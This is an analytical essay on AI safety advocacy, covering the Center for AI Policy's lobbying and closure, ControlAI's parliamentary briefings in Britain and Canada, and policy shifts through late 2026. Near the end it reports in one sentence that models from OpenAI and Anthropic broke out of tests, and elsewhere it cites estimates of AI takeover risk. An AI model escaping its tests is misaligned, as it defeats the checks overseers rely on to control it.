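80,000 Hours considers fellowships among the best ways into policy, since they provide training, money and contacts. But a fellow who joins a Republican or Democratic office in Congress may find it harder to work for the other party later.

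Zwetsloot has acknowledged that fellowships are too small to meet the need and that government should have its own permanent experts. The cost would be modest. A standard Horizon fellow receives about $150,000 a year including stipends, so 35 fellows cost about $5.3 million before overheads. That is roughly a quarter of OTA's budget in the 1990s, ignoring inflation. Congress could pay that many specialists itself, which would end the argument over who funds them, but a later majority could dismiss them, as happened to OTA's staff in 1995.

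## Persuading lawmakers directly

Unlike fellows, who do whatever work their host office needs, advocates can campaign for laws of their own choosing. Two small nonprofits, the Center for AI Policy (CAIP) in Washington and ControlAI, which began with the UK Parliament, have tried to persuade legislators one meeting at a time that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. CAIP ran out of money in 2025, while ControlAI has expanded into several countries.

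### The Center for AI Policy

CAIP started in June 2023 with a few volunteers who had no political experience. *Introducing the Center for AI Policy* names Thomas Larsen as chief executive and Jason Green-Lowe as legislative director. Green-Lowe later took over as chief executive. By early 2025 CAIP had ten staff, including two lobbyists to cover all 535 members of Congress. They tried to meet most of the staffers who handled AI policy about once a quarter, for half an hour, and held 406 meetings in under two years.

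Green-Lowe was surprised by how little many offices knew. In December 2024, at least five of them had not realised that existing whistleblower laws don't cover AI developers. A few months later, the director of a district office asked for something explaining what a data centre is.

CAIP's main proposal was a model bill, first published in April 2024. It would require companies to let private auditors examine their most advanced models. A small government office, with special powers to hire technical staff, would check the audits and could block a model's release. The bill also covered emergency powers, liability for disasters and reports on sales of AI chips. In 2025 CAIP rewrote it to rely more on auditors and less on officials, hoping to attract Republicans.

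Congress didn't pass it. CAIP reported that three senior offices had accepted its edits to their bills, for example to give a safety office more power, but it would not name the offices, and none of those bills passed either. CAIP also made a smaller contribution that is easier to check, as the only organisation listed as endorsing a bill that would have spent $5 million on screening orders for synthetic DNA. The bill was fairly uncontroversial, so the lack of other endorsements suggests that very few advocates were available.

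Green-Lowe didn't expect quick results. He wanted staffers to know and trust CAIP's proposals before a crisis made Congress act. He thought a similar chance had come in spring 2023, when prominent warnings alarmed Congress, but that safety advocates had wasted it because they lacked both a bill and the relationships to promote one.

### Why the money ran out

In May 2025 CAIP had about $150,000 left, roughly a month of its $1.6 million annual budget. By comparison, lobbying firms earned almost $92 million from AI issues in the first three quarters of 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Lobbying Soars in Washington Among Big Firms and Upstarts*, and technology companies spent millions more on their own lobbyists.

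The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) soon laid off most of its staff. It kept a small reserve for confidential reviews of important federal bills and for a network of grassroots volunteers. It said it would need about $150,000 a month for at least six months, or $900,000, to restart properly.

Funders gave Green-Lowe few specific reasons. Some said other projects looked more promising or that politics no longer seemed an effective route to AI safety, and some had heard from third parties that CAIP was a poor use of money. One large donor tried to estimate how much good CAIP's proposed laws would do and how close they had come to passing. This method is sensible, but it disadvantages any group preparing for a crisis that hasn't happened yet.

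CAIP had also made mistakes. A former employee wrote that it had hired too quickly, put some people in jobs that didn't suit them, and lost two founding members partly over disagreements about strategy. Larsen, one of those who left, had found political change harder than he expected. Green-Lowe thought funders read too much into Larsen's departure.

Green-Lowe also blamed the funders' staffing. By his count, their grantmaking teams had four academic-style thinkers for every person with a background in advocacy, and none of the teams scored applications against written criteria. US tax law also discourages funding groups that mainly lobby, because the donations aren't deductible and many foundations can't make them. Open Philanthropy, one of the funders that turned CAIP down, has said that its reasons can't be inferred from a refusal. CAIP's closure is therefore weak evidence about whether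 its approach worked.

### Researchers or advocates

Green-Lowe believed the field should have more advocates than researchers, but US AI governance had about 3.6 researchers for every advocate. He compared research to surveying land for houses. A surveyor is worth having if a thousand builders can use the survey, but if two friends have a year to build as many houses as they can, both should build.

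A simple formula shows why. Suppose each of *a* advocates does one unit of good alone, and each of *r* researchers raises every advocate's output by a fraction *m*:

total good = *a* × (1 + *mr*)

One more advocate adds 1 + *mr*, and one more researcher adds *ma*. As long as researchers outnumber advocates, *mr* is larger than *ma*, so the extra advocate adds more, however useful the research is.

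But this assumes that research does good only through professional advocates. RAND's researchers took their idea for reporting large training runs to the Senate themselves, and officials at testing institutes use research every day. If *a* includes everyone who acts on the research, it may well exceed *r*, and an additional researcher could then be worth more. Research can also show that a popular proposal would do harm, a problem that more promotion can't fix.

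Green-Lowe answered that the field already had a dozen good ideas that nobody was turning into legislation. He was probably right about Washington in 2025, since a low-cost bill on DNA screening had only one endorser. His argument supports hiring more advocates, but it doesn't establish any particular ratio.

### ControlAI's briefings

ControlAI wants an international agreement to prohibit superintelligence. It briefs legislators in person and asks each one to take a public position. In the UK, it asked them to sign a four-sentence statement. The statement notes that experts have warned of extinction, calls superintelligent AI a threat to national and global security, and urges the government to keep its promise of binding rules for the most powerful systems.

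*What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, by ControlAI adviser García Martínez, describes a campaign that ControlAI began in autumn 2024 with no contacts in Parliament. Staffers and MPs warned that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction", and the first ten supporters were the hardest to win. Numbers then rose steadily to between 40 and 50, after which supporters began introducing colleagues and growth sped up. By February 2026, García Martínez had given 140 first briefings, 126 of them to parliamentarians themselves. How a meeting went depended less on a legislator's party than on their background, such as whether they had studied computer science or had a child who worked in technology.

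By 5 May 2026, 125 parliamentarians had signed. About three full-time staff had done most of this work, in just over 160 meetings. Nearly half of the legislators who had not already supported the campaign signed after a meeting. These figures come from *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, by a forum user called lgonza and a co-author. Both belong to a group founded by ControlAI staff, which they disclose. They compared the campaign with eight others, including these three:

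| Campaign | What it asked for | Supporters | Period | Supporters per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | Binding rules for the most powerful AI | 125 | 16 months | 94 |
| People's Pledge | A referendum on EU membership | 87 | 12 months | 87 |
| Zero Hour | A climate and nature bill | 246 | 5.5 years | 45 |
| The Big Ask | A binding climate law | 412 | 3.5 years | 118 |

lgonza and the co-author conclude that ControlAI's recruitment was among the fastest they found. That is fair for the totals, but they don't count the same people. ControlAI's 125 include 32 members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures, and about half of the other 93 sit in the House of Lords and never face voters. That leaves about 46 MPs, or 35 a year. The People's Pledge recruited 87 MPs in a year, and Zero Hour's 192 MPs also work out at about 35 a year. ControlAI's result is still impressive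 for three people with an unfamiliar subject and no connections, but it isn't exceptional.

The briefings led to some activity in Parliament. The Lords held two debates on superintelligence in January 2026. In March, Alex Sobel, a Labour MP who supports ControlAI, proposed an amendment to a cyber security bill, drafted with ControlAI's input. It would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency. Eleven MPs from three parties co-sponsored it, but the Commons had not considered it by early May. By July, Luciana Berger, a former Labour MP who now sits in the Lords, was leading the campaign in Parliament with ControlAI, as Ahmed (2026) reported in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*

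ControlAI had much less contact with ministers, who have more power than backbenchers and are harder to meet. Official records from late 2024 to the end of 2025 list at least 530 ministerial meetings with the AI industry and its supporters, and about one with ControlAI.

### The Canadian hearings

ControlAI's Canadian campaign depended mostly on one person, Samuel Buteau, an AI researcher who had worked with Yoshua Bengio. In just over nine months, ControlAI briefed more than 120 MPs and senators, over a quarter of the Canadian Parliament. Buteau met 34 of them in February 2026 alone. By March, ControlAI had briefed 279 lawmakers across all the countries where it works, and more than 90 US congressional offices, according to *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* (Miotti, 2026).

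ControlAI's staff testified to two Senate and two House committees in Canada. Connor Leahy, its US director, told a Senate committee in April 2026 that superintelligence could lead to human extinction (Senate of Canada). The House ethics committee heard a request that Canada officially recognise superintelligence as a security threat that could cause extinction (House of Commons of Canada). David Krueger, who had worked briefly for the UK's taskforce, told the same committee that researchers had once feared for their careers if they raised the subject (openparliament.ca).

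Miotti, who founded ControlAI, says its work led to the hearings. That is plausible, since few others in Canada were briefing so many legislators on the subject. But many of the witnesses Miotti lists came from ControlAI or from organisations with similar views, so the hearings show that the committees were willing to listen but give little evidence of what their members concluded.

The Canadian statement is also bolder than the British one. ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* asks Canada to negotiate an international system to prohibit superintelligence and verify that countries comply, whereas in Britain ControlAI asked for rules that the government had already promised. At its launch, the Canadian statement had 33 supporters from several parties, one of whom signed on behalf of all the Bloc Québécois MPs.

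This difference helps explain why CAIP and ControlAI reported different reactions to bold proposals. Green-Lowe found that staffers gave him blank stares and ended the meeting if he mentioned a pause on superintelligence research, but would discuss mandatory audits. British legislators signed a statement about extinction that did not ask for a pause. Many politicians may accept a frightening description of the problem if the first step they are asked to support is modest.

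### From a click to a vote

ControlAI can't show how many legislators would have come to the same view without a briefing, because it didn't choose at random whom to meet. Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Schiff avoided this problem in a field experiment published in 2023. Working with an AI policy nonprofit, they emailed more than 7,000 US state legislators. Some emails told a story about AI, some offered expert information, and others were more neutral. The researchers also varied whether the emails stressed ethical questions or economic competition. Stories did about as well as expert information at getting legislators to engage, for example by clicking on a link.

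This suggests that a technical subject doesn't always need technical arguments, but a method that doubles the number of clicks could still leave the law unchanged. Clicking commits a politician to nothing, and a staffer may be the one who clicks. A politician can lose the support of party leaders, donors or constituents over a vote, and a company's lobbyist may have visited since the email arrived. Many bills also never reach a vote, and a bill that passes by twenty votes would have passed without any one lawmaker who was persuaded.

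A signature is a better sign of commitment than a click because it is public and colleagues can quote it later, but it doesn't show what the person would give up for the cause. The Big Ask campaign had 412 MPs' signatures on a parliamentary motion, which required little of them, but it also had the support of about 200,000 letter-writers and more than 100 allied organisations when Parliament passed the Climate Change Act in 2008. People on ControlAI's mailing list had sent about 10,000 emails to British politicians by May 2026.

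### Segerie's case for political will

In *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie argues that governments and companies already know of many measures that would reduce the danger but aren't using them. His examples include mandatory screening of DNA orders and risk management practices at AI companies. The nonprofit SaferAI gave the best company 35% for risk management, while a company that copied each rival's best practice would have scored 59%.

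He also cites Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who estimated the risk of an AI takeover at about 45% if governments and companies try no harder than they do today. Greenblatt first put the risk at 7% with a strong international agreement and a slowdown, then raised that figure to 19% within months. These are one person's guesses, but political effort is very valuable under either estimate.

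Segerie thinks most of the 100 to 1,000 people with the most influence over AI policy have never had a serious conversation about catastrophic risk. He runs CeSIA, a French think tank that arranges such conversations, and tells readers to discount his view for that reason.

His figures for Congress are encouraging. By mid-2026, about 40 members had publicly discussed AGI or loss of control, compared with a handful in early 2023, and a later count of 39 included 18 Republicans and 21 Democrats. He writes that the number doubles roughly every five and a half months. That can't be true of the whole period, because growing from five members to 40 in about 41 months means doubling about every 14 months. Discussing a risk also doesn't mean wanting to act on it, and Segerie counted only about three members who would push for safety even if it hurt them.

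The evidence from the United Nations is more disputed. CeSIA searched 1,534 written submissions to a UN consultation on AI governance and found "cyber" in 518, "superintelligence" in 15 and "takeover" in one. Segerie concluded that fewer than 1% explicitly raised existential risk.

A commenter replied that many submissions described the danger in other words. The commenter had an AI model read every submission and found that 108, or 7%, raised loss of control or something similar. Segerie accepted that the search for "takeover" had been too narrow, but pointed out that losing control of an AI system does not necessarily threaten humanity's existence. He checked again and found that about nine submissions, or 0.6%, mentioned extinction, permanent human disempowerment or uncontrollable superintelligence.

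Both numbers can be right, but 7% better measures whether anyone is raising the problem, because a government can require companies to keep control of their models without taking a view on extinction. Still, 7% is a small share, particularly among people who cared enough about AI governance to write in.

Segerie thinks some of the silence is deliberate. About ten organisations, most of which had signed a call for "red lines" on AI, wrote a joint submission to an international consultation. The submission named no specific risk because they feared officials would stop reading. CeSIA refused to sign it, but had removed the page about risks from its own website to look more institutional, which Segerie now regrets.

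He recommends meeting officials repeatedly. He cites a study by Broockman and Kalla in which ten-minute conversations on voters' doorsteps shifted attitudes by only about 0.08 standard deviations. He reasons that if a good conversation can do no more than that, one short meeting with a busy official will achieve almost nothing. This is hard to reconcile with ControlAI's success in getting nearly half of new contacts to sign. Legislators who agree to a meeting may be unusually open to the idea, and someone who has never thought about superintelligence has no firm opinion to defend. They may also forget about it just as easily, which would support his advice to meet them again.

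### How advocacy can backfire

Leicht (2024) judged in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy* that the policy window opened by ChatGPT had been too small for what safety advocates tried to do. California's governor had vetoed SB 1047, President Biden's executive order was in danger, and the EU's AI Act was unpopular in several important member states. Opponents had also organised and would be ready for the next bill.

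Leicht argued that part of the trouble was trying to regulate dangers that hadn't appeared yet. The burdens of such a law are immediate, while its benefits are in the future and hard to see. Advocates also need vivid examples to win attention, and their caveats get lost. Some officials had come to think AI-assisted bioweapons were more imminent than the evidence supported, and advocates lost credibility when later studies found limited risk from the models of the time. Leicht would have used the first window of opportunity to build and protect institutions such as the AI safety institutes.

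Leicht's warning about Biden's order proved correct within two months. His forecast about opponents was less accurate, since California and New York both passed laws on frontier AI in 2025, though with lighter duties than SB 1047. Institutions were also less safe than he had hoped, given what happened to the American one. He accepted that his argument would be weaker if AI became dangerous suddenly, without smaller disasters to warn people first.

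He also worried that advocacy would make AI safety a partisan issue. Allies can do this unintentionally. When the actors' union SAG-AFTRA supported SB 1047, critics could more easily portray the bill as an attempt to protect jobs. Segerie replies that AI policy is already partisan. But the near-even party split among the members of Congress he counted, and ControlAI's supporters in several parties, suggest that concern about the risk itself is not yet partisan, so advocates could still lose that cross-party support. CAIP's practice of working with both parties was a sensible precaution.

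Blunt advocates can also lose access. Segerie concedes this, noting that international bodies invite CeSIA to technical discussions partly because it doesn't look like a campaign group. He suggests having some organisations work inside such meetings while others campaign outside. Many policy fields divide the work this way, though it does little to help an insider whom officials associate with the campaigners.

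Another worry is that advocates use up the little time staffers have for AI. The former CAIP employee doubted this, noting that Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who visited CAIP's demonstration of AI risks, had since attended other events on AI safety.

Raising awareness of superintelligence could speed up a race to build it. Campaigners worry about this objection least, though it may be the most serious. Someone who learns that superintelligence is possible and close may decide that their own country has to build it first. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, has argued that raising the alarm without concrete proposals can feed this reaction, and that earlier warnings helped inspire new AI companies such as OpenAI. Segerie answers that advocates now make plenty of specific requests. Green-Lowe argues that nobody wins a race to build an AI that no one can control, so neither the US nor China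 gains by skipping safety tests.

Green-Lowe's logic is sound if politicians believe that control is the main problem, but many don't, and advocates can't choose which part of their message a minister remembers. By Segerie's own account, Anthropic's Mythos model led to a big push in the EU for technological independence, and safety seemed to fall even lower on the list of priorities.

### Working through periods of low interest

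Political attention had already fallen once. The UK hosted an "AI Safety Summit" in November 2023, but by early 2025 the series had become an "AI Action Summit" in Paris, where US Vice President JD Vance said he had not come to talk about AI safety. Whittlestone, in *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested*, recommends three kinds of work for such periods:

- making better arguments to officials or the public
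- finding policies that reduce AI risks and also serve goals the government already has
- preparing proposals for the day when interest returns

For the second, she suggests crisis planning, better monitoring of AI's abilities, and technologies that defend against AI misuse, such as faster vaccine development. A government that cares mainly about growth or national security might want all of these. She adds that the benefits beyond safety must be real, since disguising a safety policy would be dishonest.

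This approach is more practical than waiting for a disaster, and it fits what happened next. The American testing centre probably survived 2025 because of its role in national security, so it was available when Mythos alarmed the White House. But governments may accept only the part they already wanted. Segerie found that Mythos helped him discuss cyberattacks with ministers' advisers, but the conversation usually didn't move on to other risks.

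### What changed in autumn 2026

By early December 2026, politicians who had ignored AI a year earlier had reasons to take a position on it. The British prime minister wanted an international agreement on human control of AI, the side backed by AI and crypto companies had done badly in the US midterms, and members of Congress had proposed three competing bills on dangerous models.

Advocacy probably explains only part of this. Segerie himself acknowledges that Mythos and the subsequent talks between Anthropic and the White House may have raised political awareness of cyber risks more than all campaign groups combined. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic then broke out of tests in July, and AI-assisted attacks gave ministers a problem they could see. In Britain, ControlAI had spent two years making superintelligence a familiar subject in Parliament, but Burnham gave other reasons for his intervention.

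The American bills resemble CAIP's model legislation. Two of them rely on independent organisations to test models and on a government office that can stop a release, which was the core of CAIP's proposal. Nobody has shown that their sponsors took the idea from CAIP, and others had also proposed outside audits. Green-Lowe correctly predicted that Congress would want such a plan after a shock, but the group he had built to promote it was mostly gone by the time the shock came.

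He was too pessimistic about stronger measures. In 2025 he thought it would take protests on the scale of the Vietnam War protests to make Congress consider a general moratorium on advanced AI. The draft SAFE AI Act falls well short of a moratorium, but it would let officials limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities, and it has a Republican sponsor.

The midterms gave advocates more opportunities but didn't make clear what voters want. Much of the anger at AI companies was about data centres, which a politician can address without doing anything about AGI. Advocates could start from those concerns. A commenter on Segerie's post described a Social Change Lab trial that tested how about 3,500 people reacted to eleven possible harms from AI. Extinction moved them least, and reading about AI in warfare made them more worried about extinction than reading about extinction did. Job losses,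 which people often raised first, were among the harms least likely to get them to act.

These were members of the public. ControlAI's experience suggests that legislators will listen to a direct warning in a private meeting, but legislators also have to explain their votes to constituents who may care more about their electricity bills. From January 2027, advocates in Washington will be asking a new Congress to vote on particular clauses. Most of their work will be persuading members to keep the clauses about losing control of AI when companies ask to have them removed.
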